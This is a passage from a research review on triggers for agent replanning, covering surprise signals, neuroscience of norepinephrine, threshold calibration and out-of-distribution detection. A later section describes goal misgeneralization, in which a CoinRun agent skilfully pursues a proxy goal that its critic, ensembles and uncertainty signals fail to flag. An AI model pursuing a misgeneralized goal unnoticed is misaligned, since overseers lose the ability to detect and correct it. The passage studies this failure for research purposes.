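A threshold on total Shannon surprise does not reproduce these numbers, because three omissions after training at 0.9 add up to 10 bits and twelve after training at 0.6 add up to 16. A running total can also pass the threshold when nothing has changed, as can happen with the contradiction check of Goel and colleagues. The agent should instead add up how much more surprising each outcome is if nothing has changed than it would be after a flip. An omission then adds 3.2 bits after training at 0.9 and 0.6 bits after training at 0.6, and a reward subtracts the same amount. With a single threshold of 6.6 bits, the agent replans after three omissions in the first case and twelve in the second. This works only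 if the agent has an alternative to compare with its present belief.

*Fast adaptation to rule switching using neuronal surprise* (2024) describes a simulated network in which the same distinction appears without an explicit comparison. After the network learns a rule with several possible next events, its surprise signal settles at a steady level that reflects expected uncertainty. When the rule changes, the signal peaks sharply above that level.

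### A threshold that moves with the noise

Yu and Dayan propose that the brain signals expected uncertainty with acetylcholine and unexpected uncertainty with norepinephrine (also known as noradrenaline), two chemicals that nerve cells release across the cortex.

They develop the proposal using a task in which several coloured arrows appear before a light comes on at the left or right. Arrows of one colour predict the side with some fixed reliability, and the rest point at random. The experimenter occasionally changes the predictive colour and its reliability without warning. After every wrong prediction, the viewer has to decide whether the arrow was wrong by chance or a different colour is now predictive.

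An exact solution would have to keep track of every combination of colour, reliability and time of the last change, which Yu and Dayan consider impractical for a brain. Their approximation follows one colour at a time. Let ACh be the estimated probability that an arrow of this colour is wrong, and NE the probability that this is no longer the colour to follow. After a wrong prediction, the viewer should assume a change when:

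0.5 × NE > ACh × (1 − NE)

On the left is the probability that another colour matters, multiplied by a half because about half of the other arrows will have pointed to the correct side by chance. On the right is the probability that the colour still matters and its arrow happened to be wrong. Rearranging gives the rule as Yu and Dayan state it:

NE > ACh / (0.5 + ACh)

If arrows are wrong 1 per cent of the time, a norepinephrine level of 0.02 is enough to signal a change. The level needed is 0.23 if they are wrong 15 per cent of the time, and 0.375 if they are wrong 30 per cent of the time. The threshold rises with the known unreliability of the cue, as it did for the animal at the lever.

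In simulations the rule came close to the exact solution. It raised false alarms when several wrong arrows came close together by chance, mostly in the conditions where arrows were least reliable. When Yu and Dayan halved the norepinephrine signal, the simulated viewer kept following the old colour after a change and slowly came to regard it as unreliable. Halving acetylcholine made the viewer mistake many chance errors for changes. Halving both did less harm than halving either one alone, because a threshold that is too low matters less when the signal is also too low. Consistent with this, Sara and colleagues found that clonidine, a drug that lowers norepinephrine, relieves learning problems caused by damage to the acetylcholine system.

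Other drug experiments support the division of labour. When a cue has a fixed reliability, drugs that act on acetylcholine change how much animals rely on it, while drugs that act on norepinephrine have no consistent effect once the animals know the task. Rats given idazoxan, which raises norepinephrine, were quicker to notice that the way through a maze now depended on visual cues instead of location. Yu and Dayan add that such rats are readier to believe that the task has changed, which would hurt them when it has not, so they are not better learners in general.

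The rule is flawed as a trigger for planning because it switches at even odds, no matter how harmful it would be to miss a change. *Vigilance, arousal, and acetylcholine* (2022) points out that the early work on acetylcholine dealt only with inference, so it left out that an animal could act to get better information, for instance by paying closer attention.

### Norepinephrine as an interrupt

Yu and Dayan also suggest that short bursts of norepinephrine signal an unexpected change of state within a task and act as an interrupt. In a computer, an interrupt is a signal that makes the processor suspend the program it is running to handle an event such as a keystroke, so the program doesn't have to keep checking for one. An animal with interrupts could commit to a course of action and reconsider only when one arrived. *Interrupting behaviour* (2018) explores this with a simulated forager that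 risks meeting a predator. If decisions take a lot of effort and there are no interrupts, the forager's best policy appears to be resting for ever.

Several experiments show that the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of cells in the brainstem that supplies most of the brain's norepinephrine, responds to unexpected events. In *Distinct catecholaminergic pathways projecting to hippocampal CA1 transmit contrasting signals during navigation* (2024), researchers moved mice without warning from a familiar virtual track to a new one of the same length, with the reward in the same place. Activity in the fibres that run from the locus coeruleus to the hippocampus rose abruptly and stayed high. *Phasic locus coeruleus activity enhances trace fear conditioning by increasing dopamine release* (2024), which followed mice over three days, reports that the locus coeruleus responds less to a neutral tone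 as the tone becomes familiar.

Researchers use pupil width as an indirect measure in people. *Pupil-linked phasic arousal evoked by violation but not emergence of regularity* (2019) reports that listeners' pupils widened when a regular pattern in a rapid sequence of sounds broke down, but not when one emerged, even though the sounds were irrelevant to what they were doing. *How uncertain are you?* (2023) found that pupils stayed wider after unexpected changes in a learning task. High noise made real changes harder to detect, as Yu and Dayan's rule implies.

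Interfering with the system gives stronger evidence, because it shows that the signal has an effect. When researchers moved the rewards in a maze and inhibited the locus coeruleus cells that connect to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain, rats persisted with their old behaviour (*The Projection-Specific Noradrenergic Modulation of Perseverative Spatial Behavior in Adult Male Rats*, 2024). In *Spatiotemporal dynamics of noradrenaline during learned behaviour*, Breton-Provencher, Drummond and colleagues (2022) found that, during a learned task, the locus coeruleus sent a signal to many areas of the cortex after negative outcomes, and that this signal improved the response on the next trial.

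Other results don't fit the idea that locus coeruleus neurons respond only to surprise. Su, Kosillo and colleagues (2026), in *Topographic structure and function of locus coeruleus noradrenaline neurons*, recorded 241 of these neurons while mice chose between two water spouts. Firing rose in 240 of them after the cue to choose, which came on every trial. The cue came at irregular intervals, so its timing was slightly surprising, but its meaning was not. *Pharmacological and pupillary evidence for the noradrenergic contribution to reinforcement learning* (2025) notes that bursts are tied more closely to the animal's response than to the stimulus. Fan, Engborg and Sciolino (2024), in *Locus Ceruleus Dynamics Are Suppressed during Licking and Enhanced Postlicking*, gave mice new and familiar substances to lick and found that locus coeruleus activity did not depend on whether the taste was new.

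The evidence on learning from smaller-than-expected rewards is also mixed. Brink, Lui and Corbit (2025), in *Alpha-2 agonism in the locus coeruleus impairs learning*, used clonidine to suppress the locus coeruleus and concluded that this impairs such learning. But in one of their two tasks, two cues that had each brought a reward appeared together without one, and animals with and without the drug did not differ during extinction or in a test of spontaneous recovery.

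Su and colleagues' results also weaken one reason for treating norepinephrine as a general alarm. Yu and Dayan relied on evidence that cells in the locus coeruleus behave much alike. Su and colleagues traced individual cells and found that most send their fibres mainly to one part of the nervous system. The cells that connect to the cortex lie towards the top of the locus coeruleus and fired when mice switched choices and in response to reward prediction errors. Cells towards the bottom had higher background activity when mice ignored the cue. The interrupt proposal may therefore hold for the cells that reach the cortex but not for the whole system.

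Even there, a burst may not start a long search. These experiments measured learning, exploration and changes of choice, not whether the animal planned. *Locus Coeruleus tracking of prediction errors optimises cognitive flexibility* (2019) describes the interrupt as shifting behaviour towards shorter-term planning. That is useful to an animal that has just seen a predator, but it differs from the slow mode of most artificial agents.

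### Mistaking noise for change

The animal at the lever knew how noisy its rewards were and how often they changed. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*, study a learner that has to estimate both. Stochasticity is the random scatter of outcomes around their true average, and volatility is the speed at which that average moves. Both cause large prediction errors, but they call for opposite reactions. If volatility (*v*) and stochasticity (*s*) are known, the best learner moves its estimate towards each new outcome by the fraction:

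learning rate = (*w* + *v*) / (*w* + *v* + *s*)

Here *w* is the learner's uncertainty about the average before the latest change. If *w* and *v* are both 1 and *s* is 2, the learner should close half the gap between its estimate and the outcome. If *s* rises to 6, it should close only a quarter. If *v* rises to 4 and *s* stays at 2, it should close 71 per cent.

The order of the outcomes shows whether they vary because the average is drifting or because of random scatter. When the average drifts, an outcome tends to resemble the one before it, as in 5, 5, 6, 6, 7. Random scatter makes neighbouring outcomes less alike, as in 5, 8, 4, 7, 5. The learner therefore needs a series of outcomes to tell drift from scatter.

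Piray and Daw then removed the learner's ability to estimate stochasticity. The learner attributed all the noise to change, so its learning rate rose as outcomes became noisier, when it should have fallen. A learner that couldn't estimate volatility made the opposite mistake and learned more slowly when the world changed faster. The first fault would make an agent replan after every run of bad luck, and the second would make it dismiss evidence that its plan had stopped working.

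Animals seem to distinguish noise from change. When rewards stop, they give up sooner on a cue that always brought a reward than on one that brought it half the time. The odds calculation gives the same result. If there is a 1 per cent chance that rewards have stopped for good, one omission is enough to conclude that they have after constant reward, but it takes seven in a row after reward on half the trials. A learner that estimates only volatility mistakes the half-rewarded cue for a changing one and wrongly gives it up sooner than the constantly rewarded one. In another experiment, rats learned that a tone predicted a moderate shock. Those that then had a few trials without the shock learned faster when it later became stronger. The full model reproduces both results because it treats steady irregularity as noise and a break after a stable period as change.

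Piray and Daw suggest that people with anxiety underestimate noise and so mistake bad luck for change. Consistent with this, anxious participants in a study of 122 people by Huang and colleagues switched more often after a loss. However, a smaller study by Browning and colleagues found no significant overall effect of anxiety on learning rates. It is also unclear how strongly people in general adjust to volatility. *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning* (2025) re-analysed an earlier experiment and found no significant difference in learning rates between stable and volatile periods, although the unequal numbers of trials (120 and 170) may have hidden one.

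### When few states need planning

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if the states it looks for are rare. Suppose that one state in 1,000 needs planning, and that a detector raises an alarm in 95 per cent of these and in 5 per cent of the others. Among 100,000 states, 100 need planning and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises an alarm in 4,995 of the 99,900 that don't, so only 1.9 per cent of its alarms are correct.

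Whether these alarms are worth answering depends on how much the agent gains by planning where it is needed. Suppose planning reduces reward by 1 each time but adds 10 where it is needed. Answering every alarm then loses 5,090 and gains 950, so the agent would do better to ignore the detector. If planning adds 1,000 where it is needed, answering every alarm still loses 5,090 but gains 95,000. The detector is valuable in that case, because planning in every state would lose 100,000 and gain 100,000.

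To get down to one false alarm for each true one at the same hit rate, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. Adding a second detector with the same accuracy and requiring both to raise an alarm leaves fewer than three false alarms for each true one, if the detectors' errors are independent. FIPER, the robot monitor of Römer and colleagues, combines two scores in this way. However, a harmless but unusual scene may raise both scores at once, which would reduce the benefit.

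### Percentiles, conformal calibration and learning by reward

Designers rarely know how likely a score of 2.2 is to mean a mistake, so they set the threshold from data. The simplest method, used in Fast-TD-MPC, sets it at a percentile of scores from episodes not used to build the detector. If future states resemble those in the episodes, this determines how often the agent plans, but not how often planning helps. With a threshold at the 90th percentile and a fast policy that is wrong in one state in 1,000, at least 99 per cent of the alarms will be false.

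Conformal calibration adds a guarantee on the false-alarm rate. The designer chooses the highest acceptable rate, α, collects scores from *n* cases in which the fast policy did well, and sorts them from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position (*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. With 50 scores and a rate of 10 per cent, this is the 46th. If the next successful case comes from the same source as the other 50, its score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined order. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, which has a probability of 5/51, or 9.8 per cent. The plain 90th percentile, the 45th score, would give 11.8 per cent, which is above the chosen limit.

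The proof makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution and holds even if the score is poor. However, small samples limit how low the guaranteed false-alarm rate can be. With ten scores, the highest usable threshold is the largest score, which the next case exceeds with a probability of 1 in 11. Römer and colleagues had only ten successful attempts for each physical task. The guarantee also applies only to the average across situations, so a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent could mean no false alarms in nine tenths of situations and a rate of 50 per cent in the rest.

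A designer who cares more about missed cases can calibrate on states where the fast policy was wrong and set the threshold below nearly all of those states' scores. Keeping misses to 5 per cent requires at least 19 such states. If the fast policy is wrong in one state in 1,000, the designer would have to check about 19,000 states to find them.

Both methods assume that future inputs come from the same source as the calibration data, but the trigger can break that assumption by taking the agent to new states. This is probably why Fast-TD-MPC planned more often than expected from its percentile.

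An adjustable threshold can make up for some of this. The agent raises the threshold by η × (1 − α) after each false alarm and lowers it by η × α after each state without an alarm. With α at 5 per cent and η at 0.1, one false alarm raises the threshold by 0.095, and 19 states without an alarm bring it back down. If the scores stay within fixed limits, the long-run false-alarm rate settles at 5 per cent even if the inputs change. The agent has to identify which alarms were false, and it can do so by checking whether planning changed its action. But the threshold adapts only after the inputs change, so it doesn't help in the first unfamiliar state.

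Learning by reward needs no target rate. Labiosa and Hanna's meta-policy and the Thinkless language model were trained to choose between fast and slow modes with a reward that included a penalty for thinking. This is the only one of these methods that accounts for the stakes, because a serious mistake lowers the reward more than a minor one. It assumes that the mix of situations, the stakes and the resources needed for planning will be the same in use as in training.

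Rare needs are difficult to learn about this way. If one state in 1,000 needs planning and the agent tries planning once in every 100 steps, it plans where planning helps about once in 100,000 steps. It makes a thousand plans in that time, nearly all of them useless, and may learn never to plan. A designer can make the rare states more common in training, but then the agent learns the wrong base rate. Suppose one training state in ten needs planning and the detector is as accurate as before. An alarm in training is then right 68 per cent of the time. If a needed plan gains 10 and every plan subtracts 1, the agent learns to plan at every alarm, because the average gain before the subtraction is 6.8. In use, where one state in 1,000 needs planning, that average gain is only 0.19, so planning at every alarm loses more than it gains.

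## Novel situations that cause no surprise

No threshold helps if the surprise or uncertainty signal is as low in a strange situation as in an ordinary one, because lowering the threshold makes the agent replan more often but not at better moments. The signal can be low in a strange situation if the agent's model gives the situation a high probability, if its features leave out whatever is strange, or if the networks in its ensemble all make the same mistake. It can also stay low when the situation looks ordinary but the value of the outcome has changed, or when the agent has learned the wrong goal and pursues it without difficulty.

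### House numbers that surprise a model less than animals

A direct way to measure novelty is to train a model that gives every possible input a probability, and to treat an input as unfamiliar when the input itself is surprising, meaning that the model gives it a low probability. Christopher Bishop suggested this in 1994 as a safeguard for neural networks.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on photographs of house numbers (SVHN). Each image consists of 3,072 numbers. Glow's surprise averaged 3.46 bits per number on CIFAR-10 photographs it had not seen in training, but only 2.39 on the house numbers. A trigger that fires on high surprise would therefore fire more readily on the familiar kind of image.

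The same happened when they trained Glow on pictures of clothing and showed it handwritten digits, and when they replaced Glow with two other types of model. However, a model trained on house numbers assigned lower probability to pictures of animals and vehicles than to house numbers, as one would expect.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) suggests an explanation based on the difference between a probable input and a typical one. Suppose a model's inputs are lists of 1,000 numbers, each drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The logarithm of an input's probability density is a constant minus half the sum of the squared numbers. That sum is 0 at the origin, where every number is 0, and about 1,000 for a typical sample. The log density is therefore about 500 nats higher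 at the origin than at a typical sample (a nat is 1.44 bits).

But the model almost never produces a sample near the origin. Almost all its samples lie about 31.6 away, the square root of 1,000, and fewer than one in 10¹³⁸ lie within half that distance. The density is highest at the origin, but the region around it has far less volume than the shell at a distance of 31.6. A list of 1,000 zeros would therefore be an extremely unusual input, yet a trigger based on surprise would treat it as the least surprising one possible.

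Nalisnick and colleagues compare the average surprise of a batch of inputs with the level expected under the model, and raise an alarm if the difference is large in either direction. The test detected unfamiliar images in several cases where checking for high surprise alone had failed, but its success varied drastically with the type of model. It also can't detect a new source whose typical inputs all lie among the model's own typical inputs. Any detector that learns only from familiar data has a similar limit, because it must accept most familiar inputs and will also accept a new source that produces only inputs of the kind it accepts.

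### Simple images and perfect models

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) found in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* that such models give high probability to simple images of almost any kind. When they averaged the pixels of random-noise images over larger and larger blocks, the probability rose at each step until the image was a single colour. For models trained on CIFAR-10, an image's compressed file size correlated so strongly with the model's surprise (above 0.9) that file size alone would have detected unfamiliar images about as well as surprise did.

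They then subtracted the image's compressed size, in bits, from its surprise. The difference measures how much worse the trained model predicts the image than a general-purpose compressor does. The animal at the lever needed a similar comparison to tell bad luck from a change. The table gives the AUROC for two models trained on CIFAR-10. Here, the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one.

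| Unfamiliar images | Glow, surprise only | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, surprise only | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single colours | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| Traffic signs | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Other small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Other small photographs (TinyImageNet) | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
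| Random noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The correction solves the problem of detecting the house numbers. It helps much less with photographs that resemble the training images but show different things, and with PixelCNN++ it made detection of the TinyImageNet photographs slightly worse.

A better model would not necessarily make novel situations more surprising. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, point out that the average surprise at inputs from any source is the sum of the mismatch between the model and the source and the entropy of the source. Suppose a source produces outcome A on 20 per cent of draws and otherwise one of 800 other, equally likely outcomes, and an agent's model matches it exactly. The mismatch is zero, so the average surprise equals the entropy, 8.4 bits. If the source then gets stuck and produces only A, the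 entropy falls to zero and the mismatch rises to 2.3 bits. The agent's average surprise has dropped by almost three quarters, even though the source now behaves very differently.

Zhang and colleagues attribute more of the problem to the models. They reason that if the familiar source could never produce a house number, a perfect model would assign house numbers zero probability and therefore infinite surprise. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that poor models may be part of the cause. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, identify one weakness in models like Glow. These models reshape a single bell curve to fit the data, and when the data form separate clusters, the reshaped curve also covers some of the space between them. Kamoi and Kobayashi trained Glow on pictures of trousers and trainers with a separate bell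 curve for each, which almost doubled the surprise it assigned to handwritten digits. However, they had to sort the training images into groups beforehand, and they used only a small subset of each collection because the full collections would have needed many more groups.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a diffusion transformer, a modern type of image generator, can also fail badly at detecting inputs from an unfamiliar source. They argue that asking how probable an input is under the familiar source is different from asking whether it came from another source.

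In a simple example, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs assigns the same surprise to 2 and −2, although unfamiliar inputs fall near 2 about 3,000 times as often as near −2. Using this surprise to detect unfamiliar inputs gives an AUROC of 0.86. Treating larger inputs as more likely to be unfamiliar would give 0.92, but only someone who already knew that unfamiliar inputs tend to be larger would choose that rule.

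### Features that leave out the difference

Most detectors, including the one in Fast-TD-MPC, use features from a network trained for another purpose. A network learns to separate the inputs that its training rewards it for separating, and it may give nearly identical features to inputs that differ only in other ways. This is often called feature collapse.

Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance, the same kind of score as in Fast-TD-MPC, to detect dogs as a new class. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had not required the network to learn features that separate dogs from cats, so its features for dogs overlapped with those for cats.

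To test how much of this a better score could fix, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector couldn't be trained this way because it wouldn't have the unfamiliar images in advance. The classifier's remaining errors are therefore the minimum for any detector that uses those features. Even with the largest network they tried, which was trained on images from across the internet, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect on a difficult set of new images.

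Real detectors are well above that floor, mostly because they can't identify which features matter. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that worked best for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse for others.

Adding a category for "anything else" has the same limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then correctly put bottles and cans in that category, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like the familiar categories.

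In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) show that the features a network has learned to use also affect which anomalies a detector detects. They trained one network to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, using only images without ink marks, rulers or colour charts. When they tested detectors on images with ink on the skin, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score was 31.5 per cent higher for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink.

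Anthony and colleagues tested 40 detectors on seven sets of images, and most did significantly worse on marks that looked unlike the part of the image the network relies on. This contradicts the common assumption that oddities are harder to detect the more they resemble the training data. The researchers recoloured the same charts to rule out other differences between the images.

This probably happens because the Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to differences in directions where familiar inputs vary widely. Anthony and colleagues found that changes in an artefact's colour fell mainly along such directions, and that removing those directions from the calculation reduced the effect for several detectors. They named the effect after an experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit walk through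 the game.

Detection is also uneven in agents that act over time. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) compares eight detectors on nine kinds of disturbance in a spacecraft-landing game. Corrupted observations and abrupt switches between conditions were easy to detect. A detector that measures how densely past states surround the current one was best at detecting a stuck thruster, while another detector, PEDM, was best for changes in how the craft responds, though it was slow to detect them. A designer would therefore have to know which disturbance to expect before choosing a detector.

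### Networks that agree on a mistake

An ensemble may not detect a novel situation, because all its members learn from the same data, and usually in the same way. Li and colleagues give the example of a network that distinguishes cats from dogs and confidently classifies an aeroplane as a cat or a dog, because the aeroplane happens to have one of the features that separate the two animals. If every member relies on that feature, they all give the same wrong answer and their disagreement is close to zero.

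Collecting more familiar data can make this worse. Disagreement between networks reflects uncertainty about which network is right, and that uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate, even if the world still contains many unfamiliar things. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a Bayesian version of a network's last layer, which learned to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they gave it more images of those three things, its range of plausible solutions narrowed and it became worse at spotting anything else, until it was about as good as a single network. They tested a Bayesian approximation rather than an ensemble, but the reasoning applies to both.

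A language model that classifies how two sentences are related was right on 96.3 per cent of familiar examples. Li and colleagues set thresholds on its uncertainty so that 95 per cent of familiar examples passed as familiar. More than 92 per cent of examples from QNLI, a different collection that pairs questions with sentences, also passed.

Failing to detect an unfamiliar input does no harm if the fast policy handles it well. Li and colleagues note that many users would rather have a network that copes with blurred or altered images than one that reports them. The two aims can conflict. Training a network to be uncertain about a varied set of outside images improved its detection of most new categories but lowered its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10 per cent.

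### When only the worth of the outcome changes

A detector of unfamiliar input can't help when the input hasn't changed, as with the rat whose food has become repellent.

Suppose a robot is carrying a parcel along a route it has driven 500 times, and the customer cancels the order just after the robot leaves. The robot's camera images are familiar, each new position matches the prediction, and all the networks in its ensemble predict the same next turn. It has lost no reward yet, so its reward prediction error is also zero. All these signals stay low until the robot reaches the door, although replanning when the customer canceled would have avoided nearly the whole trip.

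The remedy is to provide the outcome's current value as a separate input, as Kim and colleagues did when they showed players the new value of each token before every trial. The robot could likewise check for cancellations before each stretch of road, but its designer would have to foresee that orders can be cancelled and add a separate check for every other way a delivery could become pointless.

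### Running past the coin

An agent can also pursue the wrong goal from the start without anyone noticing. In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level and must pass obstacles and enemies to reach a coin worth 10 points. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin to a random place, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

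Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization: an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training. It requires a proxy that the agent can learn more easily than the real goal, here the right-hand end of the level instead of the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the dangerous case as one in which the proxy and the real goal differ in almost no training levels but in almost all later ones. A little variety in training can help prevent it. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin much more reliably when they placed it at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels.

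Counting collected coins can hide the problem. According to *CoinRun* (2023), an agent of this kind got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels with random placement, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. Most of the successes may therefore have been accidental, with the agent running into the coin while moving right. The small difference may come from the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

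Most of the signals in this report would probably stay low as the agent passes the coin, because the coin, ledges and monsters are familiar and only their arrangement is new. Langosco and colleagues found the same behaviour in agents trained from different random starting points, so an ensemble of them would probably agree on running right.

A signal based on value would also fail. Langosco and colleagues examined the critic, which estimates the agent's future reward. Its estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The critic had also learned a slightly different goal from the part of the agent that chooses actions. When the researchers let the agent walk through the end wall, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent kept going through it in all 114 trials.

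Even repeated bad results may not change such an agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that earned rewards for visiting a set of places in the right order and learned to do so by following a partner that knew the order. Researchers then replaced the partner with one that visited the places in the worst order. The agent still followed it and did far worse than an agent acting at random, although its observations included its own past rewards. A replanning trigger based on reward prediction error would probably have fired here.

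### Asking for help too late, or at random

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether such signals could help the CoinRun agent. They trained one agent with the coin at the right and a second, the expert, with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and whenever a signal passed its threshold, the expert chose the action. They compared how often the agent got the coin with each signal when it asked for help on the same share of steps.

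Five of the signals, such as entropy, came from the agent's probabilities for its next action. The agent did better with each of the five than without help, and the five did not differ significantly. But it rarely asked for help when it met the coin in the middle of a level. It asked most often after it had run past the coin and reached the far right wall, where the coin had been in training.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that methods based on an agent's internal state respond only after a mistake has happened. This is true of the signals from the action probabilities, but not of the other internal signal they tried, a detector of anomalies in the agent's internal features. The detector made the agent ask for help throughout the level, which led to more coins. These requests came early enough but were unrelated to the coin. An agent that asked for help at random moments did about as well,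 and much better than agents that used the action probabilities, presumably because some of its requests came before it had passed the coin.

To find out how well an agent could ask for help, Trinh and colleagues trained a separate policy on the levels with random coins to decide when the expert should act. A version given the game's image called the expert on 11.4 per cent of the steps where the coin was visible and on none of the others. A version given only the first agent's internal features called the expert on 6.1 per cent of the steps where the coin was visible and 13.4 per cent of the others. It had learned to call for help near ledges, where many of the coins were.

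They infer that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. This goes a little beyond the evidence, because ledges may have been a good enough guide for the second policy, and nobody searched the features for the coin directly. The features were still useful for deciding when to ask, since both policies did far better than asking at random.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and a simulated robot arm. No method was the best in more than three environments, and asking at random was again among the more successful methods. Measures of confidence in the next action, which take little computation, did significantly better than the anomaly detector in 10 of the 19 environments.

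Danesh and colleagues also showed how to choose a threshold without access to the new conditions. They trained a weaker copy of the agent on only a few of the training tasks and used the original agent as the expert. The copy struggles on the full set of training tasks much as the original will struggle on new ones, so a threshold that works for the copy should also work for the original on new tasks. Choosing the threshold in the actual new conditions worked little better in most environments.

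The main weakness was that the rules were too simple. In 10 environments, a policy trained on the new tasks did substantially better than any rule that compared a score with a threshold. Such policies usually worked better when they saw the raw observations as well as the agent's internal features, as in CoinRun. This is compatible with Labiosa and Hanna's decision to withhold the raw state from their meta-policy, because the policies that benefited from raw observations were trained on the same tasks they were tested on.

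Learned requests for help also did well in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), in which a robot exploring an area estimated how well it would do alone and how much a person's intervention would help. In simulation, it did better than robots that compared a score with a threshold. In a study with people, it explored better and reduced the supervisor's workload. Its estimate of how much intervention would help is similar to the value of computation.

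*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) trains language-model agents to ask a person only when they need to. Agents that practised on database queries also got better at asking during software engineering tasks, and vice versa. This is the best sign so far that the ability can carry over to new kinds of task, although both involve writing code.

### Novelty without surprise, and surprise without a use for planning

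High surprise can be as poor a guide as low surprise. In tests by Serrà and colleagues, a model trained on photographs assigned the highest surprise to images of pure random noise. A robot passing a television showing static might therefore record very high surprise, but planning would not help it predict the next frame. Ambiguity can also look like novelty. Li and colleagues found that networks were much less certain about familiar photographs that contained several objects, because more than one label was correct. The networks' uncertainty separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Even when a situation is unfamiliar, planning may not help, as Goh and colleagues found in the disturbed Meta-World tasks.

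Novelty and surprise can also occur separately. A traveller who takes a train to a town she has never visited and arrives on schedule is in a new place but is not surprised. If she falls asleep on the way home and wakes at her own station an hour early, she is surprised even though the place is familiar. She has more to work out in the new town, such as which exit to take, but a trigger based on surprise would fire only at her own station.

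Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty is not surprise*, distinguished the effects of novelty and surprise in people. Participants made long sequences of choices to reach a rare reward, in an environment that sometimes changed abruptly. Novelty explained how they explored before they had found any reward, and surprise explained how quickly they revised what they had learned. The researchers could also tell the two apart in EEG recordings. Participants based their choices mostly on cached values. They used their model of the environment mainly to detect surprising events, and only marginally to plan.

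## Whether a trigger ends the regress or moves it

A trigger has to deal with both the regress of computation, in which the agent never finishes deciding whether to think, and the regress of justification, in which each rule for when to think needs a further reason to trust it. An agent can end one without ending the other. For example, a driver who tosses a coin to decide whether to check the map finishes deciding in a second but has no reason to trust the coin.

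In 1949 the philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked the idea that an action is intelligent only if intelligent planning came before it. That planning would need intelligent planning of its own, and so on, and Ryle took this endless series to show that the idea was absurd. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, replies that a series isn't absurd merely because it has no end. For example, game theorists often assume that each player knows the rules, knows that the others know them, and so on forever, yet they can state the same assumption without mentioning infinity. Mongin calls a regress harmless if, beyond some level, every further level recommends the same decision, and vicious otherwise.

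### Why the computation ends

The argument that a trigger ends the regress of computation has four premises:

1. The agent compares the signal with the threshold at every step.
2. The comparison runs automatically, so the agent never decides whether to make it.
3. The comparison takes a small, fixed amount of computation.
4. If the slow mode switches on, it finishes.

If all four hold, the agent acts after a limited amount of computation.

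Some signals take too much computation to measure at every step. In the model of Daw and colleagues, the agent gets the planner's variance only by planning, so the computation ends but the agent saves nothing. Measuring the semantic entropy of a long answer can take more computation than reasoning about the question. A developer might then want the system to decide for each question whether to measure it, which starts the regress again. The detector in Fast-TD-MPC takes 0.17 milliseconds, while planning takes 26, so the program can run the detector every time.

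The automatic comparison avoids Ryle's regress, which requires every intelligent choice to follow from an earlier one. A comparison that a circuit makes at every step isn't a choice. People may have something similar. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) describes an increasingly popular view that people monitor their own thinking largely through feelings that arise as they think, rather than by forming beliefs about how well it is going. Nobody has to decide to have these feelings. Some designs do add a decision about the trigger itself. BRACE, for example, decides whether a trigger should lead to a call to the planner, but it follows fixed rules, so the regress gets only one step longer.

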